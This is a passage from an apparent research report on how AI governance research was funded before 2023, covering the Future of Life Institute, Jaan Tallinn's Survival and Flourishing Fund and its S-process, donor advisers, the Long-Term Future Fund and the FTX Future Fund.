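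*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten awards worth $2,000,036. Two were clearly for governance. Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000, and The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study what would make competitors in an AI race keep to a safety agreement. Together, these awards make up 25% of the round. Including José Hernández-Orallo's $220,000 for research at Cambridge on types of general AI and their risks raises the share to 36%. Both shares are almost the same as in 2015, but the amounts are much smaller. The two governance awards total a third of what the Oxford-Cambridge centre had received.

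The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) describes the four parts of Dafoe's proposal, which covered Chinese AI research and policy thinking, relations between governments and AI companies, how to verify agreements on developing and using AI, and the features of AI systems that might shape how states govern them. Dafoe argued that governing advanced AI safely would need institutions that did not yet exist, and that very few academics were working on how to design them.

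### What came of the projects

Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, told Conn that the 2015 round had supported over 40 papers. That count includes papers from the technical projects, which got most of the money, and would leave out much of what the policy teams had promised, because many of their plans were not for papers. Asaro had planned a book, and Wallach had proposed three workshops, a special report and two public symposia. Vardi wanted a one-day meeting to put AI's effects on employment on the national agenda, and chose Washington partly so that the heads of funding agencies would come.

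By the time it applied, AI Impacts had made a preliminary estimate of the brain's computing performance, to help judge when hardware could match it. It was also collecting historical cases of sudden technological progress, to see whether AI might advance in jumps too. Its $49,310 grant was for continuing this work and publishing it as free articles.

Open Philanthropy thought the greatest risk was that the research would contribute nothing useful to AI safety. It planned to track publications and conference talks, but did not expect to know with confidence how well the projects were succeeding, because the full benefits lay in the long-term growth of the field. It also thought it fairly likely that other funders would have paid for some of the projects anyway.

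If the grants were meant to build the field, one measure of their success is whether the recipients stayed in it. Dafoe's programme became GovAI, and AI Impacts was still operating in 2022, but by then both relied on Open Philanthropy for much of their funding. The institute had helped them early on, when $50,000 or $276,000 made a real difference to a small team, but it did not become their main funder. It is hard to say how much its grants contributed to their survival, since Open Philanthropy might have found them anyway.

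### Why the institute did not become a lasting second funder

The institute was distributing money from a single pledge and had no endowment. Excluding Open Philanthropy's contribution, the two rounds account for about $7.5 million of Musk's $10 million. Musk had turned to OpenAI by 2016, and no other donor took over the programme.

The Future of Life Institute's tax filings, as listed in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show contributions falling from $2.7 million in 2018 to $480,000 in 2020, and expenses from $3.0 million to $470,000. These filings probably leave out some of the research grants, because the institute made its awards through a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which a donor or its representative recommends grants. For 2015 the institute reported spending $2.9 million, but its tax filing shows $1.7 million. Some researchers may therefore have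 been receiving instalments in 2020 that do not appear in the filing. Even so, an organisation raising less than $500,000 a year could not have promised another $2 million round.

The institute also received money from funders that governance researchers could approach directly. The EA Forum's wiki lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, which probably includes the 2015 top-up, and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

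The design of the grants made it hard for recipients to continue their work afterwards. A grant lasted three years at most, and nobody could count on another competition when it ended. Conventional funders were unlikely to take over. In both calls for proposals, the institute told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally not be a good candidate for the National Science Foundation, the US military research agency DARPA or a company. It wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone because it was speculative, long-term or outside the mainstream. This was a sensible way to avoid duplicating other funders, but it left researchers dependent on the few donors who liked such work. A governance group that needed to pay salaries after 2018 depended largely on Open Philanthropy.

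### Vitalik Buterin's gift

The institute became much richer in 2021, when Buterin gave it a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency token. Intellispect, which compiles data from tax filings, lists $665.9 million in non-cash gifts to the institute that year. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin questions political pivot by AI safety group* reports that the institute sold the tokens for less, roughly $500 million, though Buterin had expected it to get only $10 million to $25 million because the market for them was so thin. The gift was unconditional, and the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* says Buterin has no role in the institute's decisions.

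The institute was rich enough to have become the second funder that the field lacked. It ended 2021 with $537 million and lost $151 million on its investments in 2022, which would have left $386 million if it had spent nothing. US law requires most private foundations, but not public charities like the institute, to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. At that rate, the institute could have spent $19 million a year indefinitely. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's clearly governance-related awards in 2022 came to about $11 million.

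The institute's first plans were much more modest. *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced a programme of $25 million over several years to reduce existential risk, the most Buterin had expected the whole gift to fetch. The Future of Life Institute named computer science, behavioural science, and policy and governance as the three areas for academic grants and fellowships. The first awards did little for governance, however. From almost 100 applicants, a panel of 25 academics chose eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher, all for work on AI safety (Jones, 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*). The institute had designed the postdoctoral fellowship for computer scientists.

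In 2021 the institute also made three grants to organisations, worth $13.4 million. The largest was $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which managed the institute's donor-advised fund, and $3.25 million went to a nonprofit developing tools for finding the truth in the news. The only grant with an obvious link to AI governance was $120,000 to The Future Society, a think tank, for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act.

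The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes five of the next year's grants, totaling $3.7 million. One was for governance and gave $450,000 to the AI Policy Hub at Berkeley, which trains graduate students in AI policy research. CSER received $1 million for its work on existential risks in general, some of which concerns AI. The largest of the five, $1.1 million, was for conserving biodiversity through genetic sequencing.

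The institute also did its own policy work and pressed the EU to cover general-purpose AI in the AI Act. In 2022 it spent $4.4 million on its activities, of which 15%, or about $660,000, went to staff costs for advocacy in Europe and the United States. If all of this counts as governance research, along with the full CSER, Berkeley and Future Society grants, the total for 2021 and 2022 is $2.2 million, less than 0.5% of what the tokens raised. The Berkeley grant alone is less than 0.1%. The annual report describes only some grants, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

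Even so, most of the money left the institute in 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* shows $372.7 million in grants to charitable organisations that year, a hundred times the value of the five grants it described, and only $11.6 million in net assets at the end of the year. Much of the grant money probably went to related organisations that would hold it for later. One of them may have been the Future of Life Foundation, a sister organisation that received $25 million in contributions in 2022, according to Cause IQ. The institute also covered most of the $46 million it spent in 2025 from what it called "funds functioning as an endowment", which would be hard to explain if the money had gone to unrelated charities three years earlier.

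The delay also had practical causes. The institute had four employees in 2021 and spent much of the following year hiring and reorganising. Governance researchers looking for a funder independent of Open Philanthropy could see that the institute was now rich, but by December 2022 it had not yet held a grant competition for them.

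## Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Apart from Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn was probably the steadiest funder of research on governing transformative AI. From 2019 much of his giving went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $46 million in grants by the end of 2022, nearly all of it his money. About $5 million of that was for groups that mainly study AI governance. The fund gave these groups a second place to apply, though its advisers largely came from the same small community as the applicants. Its support also varied, and a group that was well funded one year could get almost nothing the next.

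### From personal gifts to a fund

Tallinn helped build Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa and later invested in start-ups, according to *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), a profile by the Singapore AI conference SCAI. He had already supported the study of existential risk for years when he gave an interview at an effective altruism conference, *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, judged that no other technology investor, including Musk, had done as much about the danger from AI.

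At first Tallinn gave money directly, to MIRI among others, and helped found CSER and the Future of Life Institute. Little of this was aimed specifically at governance. A researcher who wanted his support had to know him or work for an organisation that did.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) made the money somewhat easier to get. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, founded the charity in 2017 to give free help to university groups working on existential risk. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, by July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and about $5 million from other donors. Tallinn and his fund therefore supplied about half of the total, and Open Philanthropy about a fifth.

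BERI also used Tallinn's donations to make grants to other organisations. In 2019 it gave about $2 million through this programme to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Critch set up with Tallinn's support. The fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly collects and evaluates applications, while the donors make most of the grants themselves. BERI continued to handle grants for people who needed a charity to receive the money, such as Tallinn's 2021 grant for Trager and Barnhart's work with GovAI.

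In 2020 Tallinn tied his giving to the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge* covers 2020 to 2024. His commitment for 2021 was $14.4 million, which is 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year ($718.11). *Jaan Tallinn’s 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reports that he gave $22 million, including $1.9 million for organisations that would pass it on as smaller grants.

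A pledge like this protects recipients from a donor who loses interest, but it exposes them to swings in the price of cryptocurrency. It can also produce more money than the donor can give away well. Tallinn expected that if the price held, the sum would exceed what the fund's selection process could handle alone.

### The S-process

The fund calls its selection method the S-process, for "simulation process". A donor using it chooses advisers, called recommenders, and lets software combine their judgments. A round works roughly like this:

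1. Tallinn chooses five or six recommenders.
2. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The curve depends on the value of the first dollar, the most the applicant could usefully spend, and how quickly the value falls in between.
3. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
4. Tallinn and any other funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each recommender controls.
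5. The software takes turns on the recommenders' behalf. On each turn it gives $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, taking into account what the applicant has already received from the others.
6. The funders adjust the results if they wish. They can also make grants that the process did not recommend.

In an invented example, two recommenders, Ana and Raj, each control $60,000, which they spend in steps of $20,000. Three applicants could each use up to $60,000. The table shows how many points of value each recommender assigns to each applicant's first, second and third $20,000.

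| Applicant (invented) | Ana | Raj |
|---|---|---|
| Governance group | 10, 6, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Technical lab | 7, 5, 3 | 9, 8, 4 |
| Online forum | 1, 0, 0 | 6, 3, 0 |

Ana goes first and funds the governance group (10 points). Raj funds the lab (9). Ana chooses the governance group again because its second step is worth 6, while the lab's is worth 5. Raj gives the lab its second step (8). Ana gives the lab its third (3) because another step for the governance group is worth only 2. The lab now has all it can use, so Raj gives the last step to the forum (6). The governance group ends up with $40,000, the lab with $60,000 and the forum with $20,000.

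If Tallinn trusted only Ana and gave her the whole $120,000 to allocate, the governance group and the lab would get $60,000 each and the forum nothing. If he trusted only Raj, the lab would get $60,000, the forum $40,000 and the governance group nothing. The last $20,000 would stay unspent, because Raj sees no further use for it.

The governance group got $40,000 even though Raj thought it worthless. A committee that funded only what both members liked would have turned it down. The fund intends this, and notes in its announcements that the process favours applicants whom at least one recommender is excited about. This should help unusual research, including many governance projects. Recommenders also gain nothing by exaggerating, because the software never compares Ana's points with Raj's, and the result would be the same if Ana multiplied all her numbers by ten.

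However, the method rewards applicants who ask for a lot. Suppose a recommender's curve falls in a straight line from the first dollar to zero at the last dollar a group can use. If the group can use $200,000, the next dollar after $150,000 is worth a quarter as much as the first. If the group makes a plausible case for $400,000, the next dollar after $150,000 is worth five-eighths as much as the first, and the group is likely to get more. This puts a two-person policy project with a modest budget at some disadvantage against a growing laboratory.

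### What governance groups received

The tables below total the grants in the fund's lists from 2019 to 2022. The list on its website leaves out $1.09 million that Tallinn gave in late 2019, which appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). The amounts are recommendations, and a few may never have been paid. The true totals may also be somewhat higher, because until mid-2021 any recommender could veto the public endorsement of a grant, which kept it off the round's announcement.

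The categories reflect a judgment about what each group mainly did. The first row covers groups that study AI governance, strategy or forecasting. The second covers institutes and policy groups that work on existential risk in general, including AI.

| Grants recommended, $ million | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance and strategy | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 11% |
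| Existential risk in general | 0.3 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 13% |
| Technical AI safety | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 12.3 | 27% |
| Community building | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 17% |
| Pooled funds and a donor adviser | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 7% |
| Everything else | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 26% |
| Total | 2.9 | 5.4 | 19.4 | 18.3 | 46.0 | |

Technical safety received about two and a half times as much as governance over the four years, and six times as much in 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) included the largest grant of 2022, $2,179,000 for the Alignment Research Center, a technical group. That was twice what all the governance groups together received that year. Community building also received more than governance. The online forum LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that grew out of it, received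 $3.6 million, more than any other recipient.

Ten recipients make up the governance row:

| Grants recommended, $ thousand | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 0 | 0 | 1,218 | 0 | 1,218 |
| AI Impacts | 100 | 60 | 303 | 546 | 1,009 |
| GovAI, with Trager and Barnhart | 0 | 0 | 861 | 0 | 861 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 90 | 349 | 48 | 15 | 502 |
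| Legal Priorities Project | 0 | 0 | 265 | 115 | 380 |
| The Future Society | 50 | 197 | 0 | 84 | 331 |
| Modeling Cooperation | 50 | 74 | 83 | 83 | 290 |
| SaferAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 214 | 214 |
| Convergence Analysis, two AI projects | 0 | 0 | 137 | 0 | 137 |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The Center on Long-Term Risk is the hardest of these to classify because some of its work is technical. It studies how advanced AI might lead to vast suffering, for instance through conflict between AI systems. Leaving the center out lowers the governance share from 11% to 8%.

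Governance's share rises to 18% under a wider definition that includes Alpenglow, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and a British parliamentary group for future generations. Alpenglow, better known as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, advises the British government on extreme risks and received $2.8 million, more than any recipient except LessWrong and Lightcone. These three groups mainly tried to influence policy, so counting all their money as research would overstate research funding.

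The median grant to the ten groups was $74,000, less than a third of Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant. But the grants were usually for general support, so a group could spend the money on whatever it needed most. For a new team, this can be more valuable than a larger grant restricted to a fixed project.

The grants were also hard to plan around. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute received $349,000 in 2020, $48,000 in 2021 and $15,000 in 2022. GovAI and the Center on Long-Term Risk did well in 2021 but received nothing in 2022. Some of these groups may have asked for less, or not applied, because they had found money elsewhere. But the recommenders changed from round to round, and under the S-process a group can lose most of its support when one enthusiastic recommender leaves. Of the ten groups, only Modeling Cooperation, which studies competition to build AI, had a roughly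 steady income from the fund, and that income was very small.

### The smaller co-funders

Tallinn gave about 90% of the $46 million under his own name. Another $3.1 million came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own account, which started with $2 million from him. The fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists this account as a separate funder alongside Tallinn and Jed McCaleb. If all the account's money was originally Tallinn's, the fund's effective number of funders was 1.07.

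McCaleb gave about $990,000 over four rounds in 2020 and 2021. One-fifth of this went to the governance groups AI Impacts, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, The Future Society and GovAI. The Casey and Family Foundation, the only other outside donor, gave $500,000 in late 2021, all to Lightcone. Neither took part in 2022, when Tallinn was the only funder in both rounds.

McCaleb would have been a natural third source of money for governance groups, but would have added less security than a donor whose wealth and advice were independent of Tallinn's. Both fortunes came from cryptocurrency, so they were likely to shrink at the same time. Governance researchers also mostly reached both donors through the same application and the same recommenders, so both were likely to get bad advice at the same time.

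### How independent the fund's judgment was

Tallinn's money came from a different source than Open Philanthropy's, and he did not need its approval, so he could have kept funding work on AI if Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about it. It is harder to tell whether his advisers saw the field differently enough to find good projects that Open Philanthropy missed.

The fund named only some of its recommenders. Five rounds between late 2019 and late 2022 had six recommenders each, and the announcements name the people in 17 of those 30 places. Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong and then Lightcone and was also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, held four of the 17. Critch was a recommender in 2019. Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, was one in early 2021, and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, was one in late 2022.

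Several recommenders therefore worked for organisations that applied. In early 2021 AI Impacts received $303,000 in the round that Grace helped to judge, and LessWrong and Lightcone received $1.9 million across the two 2021 rounds. Recommenders with a conflict of interest could not direct money to the organisation concerned, so other recommenders must have supported these grants. But those recommenders were judging colleagues, and might one day apply for grants themselves. Critch's own research at Berkeley received $898,000 in early 2021.

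The fund had no formal link to effective altruism, but many of its grants went to groups close to the movement. In the second round of 2021, two charities with "effective altruism" in their names received half the money, according to the fund's list. Some of that money was for separate projects, such as GovAI and Alpenglow, that used the Centre for Effective Altruism as their legal home. This is weak evidence about what the recommenders believed, but it does show how closely connected the applicants were.

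Open Philanthropy also funded some of the governance groups that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported. Two of them, GovAI and AI Impacts, alone received 38% of the fund's governance money. A sizeable part of Tallinn's money therefore went to groups that might have survived without it. The overlap doesn't prove that one funder copied the other, since two funders judging independently should both like a good project.

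The two funders differed most in their support for Washington think tanks. From 2019 to 2022, the fund gave nothing to CSET, the Center for a New American Security or the Wilson Center, three of Open Philanthropy's main recipients in governance. It instead supported small nonprofits, several of them in Europe, such as Alpenglow in London and the Simon Institute in Geneva. This may be partly because the S-process considers only applicants, and a think tank with millions from Open Philanthropy had little reason to compete for $100,000.

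The fund also had broader interests outside AI. It supported research on feeding people after a nuclear war, new "charter" cities with their own laws, voting reform and longevity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) marked one grant in early 2022, $100,000 for the Earth Law Center, as controversial because a recommender wanted to publicly disown it. The grant went ahead anyway, so the process could fund things that some of its judges opposed. No governance grant in either 2022 round was marked as controversial.

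In 2022 Tallinn tried to bring in more outsiders by giving "speculators" money to award before a round had finished. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that he had received $200,000 to give away. If a speculator gave more than the recommenders later thought right, the applicant kept the larger amount.

The speculators sometimes chose differently from the recommenders. In early 2022 the recommenders suggested $5,000 each for a science school in Maine, a coding programme called AddisCoder, a foundation in Ghana and a caving society. Speculators had already given these groups between $10,000 and $30,000. Governance researchers gained very little from this. Of the ten groups in the table, only the Oxford China Policy Lab received a speculation grant in 2022, for $13,645.

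Tallinn's fund therefore provided a partly independent second opinion on which work deserved funding, but its size limited what it could support. The $5 million it gave to AI governance over four years was about a third of what CSET alone received from Open Philanthropy in an average year. It could help a small group start or get through a difficult year, but a centre with ten salaried researchers would still have needed another funder.

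## Donor advisers, pooled funds and the FTX Future Fund

Donor advisers and pooled funds gave governance researchers more possible sources of money before 2023, but they brought in few new large donors. Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge advised wealthy people, mostly in private, and it is unclear how much money they directed to AI governance. The Long-Term Future Fund made many small grants, and nearly half its money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. The FTX Future Fund did bring in a new large donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, but the fund lasted less than nine months and spent little on governance.

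### Advisers to wealthy donors

Longview is based in London and began as Effective Giving UK. According to its post on the EA Forum, it has advised very wealthy people since 2018. The advice is free, and clients can ask for a few recommendations or for help with a whole programme of giving, including reading, events and checks on how each grant turned out.

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes how its staff choose projects today. They start with a long list from their own research and outside experts. For the most promising projects, they ask what would happen without the grant, how good the key people are, and how the work could fail or do harm. They then settle the open questions, agree on a budget and write down predictions. If at least two of them think a project is exceptional, they recommend it to clients in a report that includes the best case against it. The client makes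 the final decision.

Outsiders have seen little of this process. Townsend (2023) reviewed Longview for Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to pledge part of their income, in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*. He read some or all of the reasoning behind six grants or investigations, plus material on a small public fund, and thought the process worked as intended. But he saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded, so he could not tell much about how selective it was. He disclosed a conflict of interest, since Giving What We Can had started the public fund and asked Longview to run it.

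*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (Skoglund and Jona, 2023) reported that Longview had moved more than $55 million by October 2023 and expected to advise on more than $10 million that year. The total before 2023 was therefore probably between $45 million and $55 million. That total covers every cause Longview worked on, including nuclear weapons and pandemics, and the share for AI governance is unclear. In July 2022 Longview's three focus areas were existential risk, research on global priorities, and changing institutions to take more account of the long term, so AI governance was at most part of two of them.

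The best-documented client is Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Effective Giving UK was his first contact with effective altruism. According to Open Philanthropy, his work with Effective Giving UK led to a partnership in which he helped fund Open Philanthropy's grants on catastrophic risks, a category that included grants to the Future of Humanity Institute. The adviser had found a new donor, but he relied on the same grantmaker as Moskovitz and Tuna, so a researcher whom Open Philanthropy had turned down was no better off. A list of funders compiled from the names on grants would leave Delo out, so such lists can understate the number of donors.

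Longview depended on other funders too. By July 2022, it had received $15 million from the FTX Future Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, according to an earlier version of the EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy*. The FTX money was mainly for Longview to pass on. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* records that its grant supported one employee's work on nuclear security over two years. It is less clear who paid Longview's running costs at the time. A more recent version of the EA Forum entry lists Open Philanthropy and several private donors, including Justin Rockefeller, as funders, and Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* records about $4 million in later grants for running costs. A client who wanted a view of AI independent of Open Philanthropy's would have had reason to ask who covered those costs.

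In August 2022 Longview and Giving What We Can opened the Longtermism Fund to donors of any size. Their announcement on the EA Forum named GovAI as one of four organisations the fund would probably support. By December it had raised just over $175,000 from 295 people, about $600 each. None of it went to GovAI. Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) lists the first four grants:

- $70,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for technical research at Berkeley
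- $60,000 to SecureBio, for preventing pandemics
- $30,000 to Rethink Priorities, for research on existential risks and how to improve the long-term future
- $15,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks, for nuclear policy

These were new donors, but their money may not have changed what the recipients could spend. The announcement warned that large funders would often respond to the fund's grants by giving the same organisations less. Suppose Open Philanthropy had planned to give a group $500,000 and cut this to $430,000 after the fund gave it $70,000. The group would still receive $500,000, and Open Philanthropy could spend the other $70,000 on its next choice. The announcement presented this as a benefit for donors who shared Open Philanthropy's values and advised other donors to consider giving elsewhere.

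Members of Founders Pledge, mostly founders of start-ups, promise to give away part of what they make when they sell their companies, and its researchers suggest where to give. In 2022 the researchers looked into the risks of autonomous weapons and military AI, a subject on the border between present harms and transformative AI. Founders Pledge also has a pooled fund for catastrophic risks, which Giving What We Can had not evaluated by November 2023. Members can ignore the research and give to any charity, so the sums they have pledged are a poor guide to how much any one field received. It is unclear how much of their money reached AI governance before 2023.

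### The Long-Term Future Fund

Researchers without wealthy contacts could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund. A few managers ran it, some of them while holding other jobs in the field. The fund spent only $1.4 million in 2020 but grew quickly. The table uses the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) and later payout reports.

| Period | Total | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to spring 2021 | $1.65m | 27 | $61,000 |
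| To July 2021 | $0.98m | 18 | $55,000 |
| August to December 2021 | $2.08m | 34 | $61,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16m | 327 | $37,000 |

*Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022) gives the figures for late 2021, and *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives those for the last period. The fund then accepted 37% of applications and typically answered within a month. Its grants suited a student or an independent researcher but were too small for a centre, although a few went to young organisations.

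Governance received a modest part of this. In the round that ended in spring 2021, the Legal Priorities Project, which does legal research on protecting the long-term future, received $135,000. Tegan McCaslin received $80,401 for research on AI strategy and forecasting, and the economist Anton Korinek received $71,500 for an online course on the economics of transformative AI. Together these grants were 17% of the round, or 22% with the $80,000 that David Manheim received to study how the risks from AI fit together. Most of the other AI grants were for technical research.

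Bergal and colleagues put Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's income in 2022 at about 45%. On the fund's own list of sources, Open Philanthropy accounts for 40%, direct donations for about half, and other institutions for the rest. Tallinn gave $675,000 in 2021 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to which the managers had applied for $1 million to $1.5 million.

The two funds also shared the cost of supporting applicants. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave up to $200,000 to David Krueger, who was starting an AI safety laboratory at Cambridge. It expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to want to support him too, so the two agreed that the first $120,000 of anything that fund awarded him would go back to the Long-Term Future Fund. If the second award had been $150,000, Krueger would have gained only $30,000 from it. The arrangement divided the cost fairly and freed money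 for other applicants, but it made a second award worth much less to Krueger than its stated amount.

Some applicants did get money from private donors this way. In its reports for 2021, the fund said it had passed four applications, worth $230,000 in all, to private donors, whose grants did not have to be public. Another donor gave $372,000 to a forecasting tournament on existential risk after the fund had contributed $200,000. These donors are anonymous, so they may have been new to the field or may already have given through Open Philanthropy or Longview.

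### Tracing a grant to its donors

GovAI's accounts list the Long-Term Future Fund as the source of the $177,000 that helped it become an independent nonprofit in 2021. The fund was GovAI's third-largest funder, after Open Philanthropy and Tallinn. Both of them also gave to the fund, so GovAI's three largest sources of money overlapped.

A pooled fund mixes its donors' money, so tracing that money to particular grants requires an assumption. The simplest is that every grant contains the same mix of donors as the whole fund. Open Philanthropy's share in 2022 was about 45%. Tallinn's $675,000 was 14% of the $4.7 million the fund awarded between November 2020 and December 2021. Applying these shares to the $177,000 gives about $80,000 from Open Philanthropy, $25,000 from Tallinn and $72,000 from everyone else. These figures are rough because the shares come from different years.

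| GovAI's main funding to July 2022 | By name on the grant | By original donor |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $2,988,000 (79%) | $3,067,000 (81%) |
| Tallinn | $591,000 (16%) | $616,000 (16%) |
| McCaleb | $17,000 (0.5%) | $17,000 (0.5%) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $177,000 (5%) | |
| The fund's other donors | | $72,000 (2%) |

The Long-Term Future Fund therefore brought in donors not already on the list, but they supplied only about 2% of the money. GovAI's effective number of funders falls slightly, from 1.53 to 1.45. The unnamed funder who paid the other $80,000 of GovAI's request could have been a new donor or one already counted.

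Tracing a pooled fund's money to its donors matters more for a group that gets as much from the fund as from each of its other funders. A group that received $100,000 each from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund would appear to have three equal funders, and to risk a third of its income if Open Philanthropy withdrew. But if Open Philanthropy supplied 45% of the fund's money, as before, it would be the source of $145,000 of the group's $300,000, and the group could lose nearly half its income.

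Tracing the money also doesn't show who decided how to spend it. Asya Bergal, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote the fund's case for the GovAI grant. She thought GovAI had done most good by training researchers, who might not have joined a group without its ties to academia, and she worried that it would lose some prestige by leaving Oxford. Bergal and colleagues also mentioned in GovAI's favour that its work had informed the thinking of Muehlhauser, who chose Open Philanthropy's governance grants. Small donors to the fund had paid for a project partly because one Open Philanthropy employee recommended it and another had found GovAI's work useful. Bergal's judgment may well have been right, but it was not very independent of Open Philanthropy.

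### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as part of the charity of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Its launch post lists a team of four: Nick Beckstead (who had worked at Open Philanthropy), Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill (a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism). By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, nearly three times the amount the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in four years.

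The team found projects in three ways. The figures in the table come from the team's June update on the EA Forum. The amounts do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Method | Grants | Total | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31m | $11m |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $27m | $5m |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73m | $5m |
| All | 262 | $132m | $20m |

Regranting, the most unusual of these, gave part-time grantmakers their own budgets and let them find projects. The first version had 21 regrantors with budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars (Future Fund, 2022). In April the team expanded it to more than 100 people, some with as little as $100,000, and set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. Staff checked each proposal from a regrantor for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors based on the amount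 and quality of their grants, and paid them more if it later supported a project they had started.

Regranting might have suited governance research, where a good project can depend on one person a funder's central staff don't know. In biosecurity policy, a regrantor read a paper by a law student, Braden Leach, and got a grant approved within 24 hours, before Leach had to answer a law firm's job offer. The team said they would otherwise have missed most of the opportunities funded through regrants.

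More than half the regrantors had made no grants by June. Staff thought they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantors, so it is hard to say how much the regrantors changed the decisions rather than found the projects. The fund did not publish their names, so an applicant outside their social circles could not easily approach one. Although the scheme had over 100 regrantors, it had only one donor. Counting each regrantor as a funder would repeat, on a much larger scale, the mistake of counting the Long-Term Future Fund separately from Open Philanthropy.

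The FTX Future Fund hoped its open call would draw new projects from technology founders outside effective altruism. It gave people three weeks to apply, received more than 1,700 applications and funded 4% of them. Most of the applications the team liked came from people already in the movement or already working on the same problems. A commenter on the fund's update objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to work out a proposal. If so, the small share from outsiders reflects the deadline more than the number of outsiders who could have proposed good projects.

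AI governance did not get much from any of the three methods. The grants that the fund had published by July include these:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Priorities Project, two grants | Legal research on the long-term future | $1,180,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists | Work on AI policy and high-skill immigration | $1,000,000 |
| Olle Häggström, Chalmers University | Research and policy work on risks from AI | $380,000 |
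| Modeling Transformative AI Risks | A quantitative model of AI risks and responses | $272,000 |
| AI Impacts | A repeat of its survey of AI experts | $250,000 |
| Everett Smith | A policy retreat on governing AI | $35,000 |

The governance grants on the fund's list total $3.1 million, and much of the two largest paid for work on other subjects. Adding the general grants to Rethink Priorities and to the Simon Institute, which works with the United Nations on existential risk, brings the total to $4.6 million. That is still less than the $5 million the fund gave one technical recipient, Ought, for an AI research assistant. Neither GovAI nor CSET is on the list. This may be partly because the fund told regrantors it was less likely to approve organisations that effective altruist donors already supported. The list was incomplete, so the governance total could be higher.

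Estimates of the fund's total spending on AI safety also differ. The June update listed 76 AI grants worth $20 million, while a later count from the fund's database came to about $32 million by August. New grants probably explain some of the difference, since in June the team expected to make another $25 million of grants soon across all areas. Classification may also explain some of it, because a grant to a forecasting platform or a general grant to a research institute could count as AI safety or as something else. The AI grants published by July add up to only about $14 million, so outsiders cannot check the larger figures grant by grant. All these figures measure what the fund had promised, which was more than it could pay.

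### The collapse

In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money and found that the exchange did not have it. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding the exchange's customers.

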